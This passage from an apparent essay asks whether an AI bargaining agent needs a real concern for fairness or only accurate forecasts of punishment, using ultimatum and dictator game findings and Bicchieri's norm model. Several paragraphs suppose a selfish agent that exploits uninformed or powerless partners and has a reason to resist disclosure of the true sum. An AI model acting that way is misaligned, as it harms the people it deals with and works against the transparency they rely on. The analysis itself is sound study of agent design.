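The forecaster treats people fairly in the ordinary ultimatum game without valuing fairness, so some might argue that an agent needs only accurate forecasts. If people can see and punish unfair treatment, and the agent predicts this correctly, even a selfish agent will avoid unfair offers because they will earn it less.

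The argument assumes that people can see when an offer is unfair, and the hidden-sum experiments show how important that assumption is. Feigned interest in bargaining exploits the same ignorance. Defenders of the argument can answer that we should give people better information. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's (2004) *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, knowing the sum increased both offers and rejections. But an agent that earns more when its partner is uninformed has a reason to resist disclosure.

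People must also be able to punish unfairness, which recipients in dictator games and responders in impunity games cannot do. Outside the laboratory, people may have no way to punish an agent that controls something they urgently need. Refusing can also become too expensive, as it did for most of the villagers offered part of a year's income.

Finally, the agent has to predict punishment correctly, even though data on low offers are scarce and punishment varies between societies. Better data would reduce its errors, but an agent that searches for the most profitable offer will tend to find the errors that remain.

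Even if all of this holds, the agent will be only as fair as its partners force it to be. With Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, it would maximize its reward by offering a third rather than an equal split. In places where people fine generous contributors heavily, an agent that predicts those fines accurately may even learn to contribute nothing.

### Does an agent need to value fairness?

Some people will be unable to see or punish unfairness, and a purely selfish agent has no reason to treat them well, even if it is good at anticipating punishment. If designers can give the agent the same concern for fairness that people have, it will treat these people fairly anyway.

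One objection is that we could instead change the situation, by telling people the sum or giving them a right to refuse. This would help in many cases, but someone would have to foresee each one. And if the agent's only purpose is to maximize its earnings, it needs no concern for people who cannot punish it, because exploiting them is more profitable.

A motive is also probably not the only way to make an agent fair. A developer could require the agent to offer half of the real sum and check that it does, without giving it any dislike of inequality. Such a rule is easy to write for a game with one pot of money, but much harder for a job negotiation where the two sides value pay, hours and location differently.

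The most difficult assumption is that designers can choose the right motive. Human proposers took advantage of hidden sums, so an agent with the same motives might too. Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow a fairness norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to. People may stop behaving fairly when those expectations disappear.

Designers could instead give the agent an unconditional dislike of inequality, with a β above 0.5. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, cite Rotemberg's objection that such a value would make people implausibly altruistic. This objection doesn't apply to machines, but the agent would be more generous than the average person, and others could exploit it, as they exploited some inequity-averse agents.

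An agent with a built-in preference for equal splits can also apply a standard that many people in a given society or situation do not share. Bicchieri notes that people in some small-scale societies hardly ever rejected even very low offers. In American experiments, proposers offered less after winning their role in a contest, and responders rejected no more often than usual. When Bicchieri surveyed 126 students about the dictator game, 56 percent expected most people to keep everything, and about two-thirds of this group did not think that would be unfair.

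Supporters of shared motives have a good reply, which is to build in a concern for local norms instead of equality. In Bicchieri's model, a proposer who offers x out of M gets a utility of

M − x − k·max(N − x, 0)

if the responder accepts, where N is the offer that the norm requires and k is how much the proposer cares about meeting it. Offering one more unit costs 1 and reduces the penalty by k, so a proposer with k above 1 offers N. If N is half of M and k is 2β, this is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's formula for offers up to half. But N can be lower after a contest, or different in another society, without any change in k.

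To use this formula, an agent has to estimate N, so it still needs a model of what people consider fair. The source of that estimate can change its offer. In the example with a hidden sum of 200, an agent might offer 100 if it learned N from people's stated standards, but 50, as the selfish forecaster does, if it learned N from what human proposers do when the responder does not know the sum.
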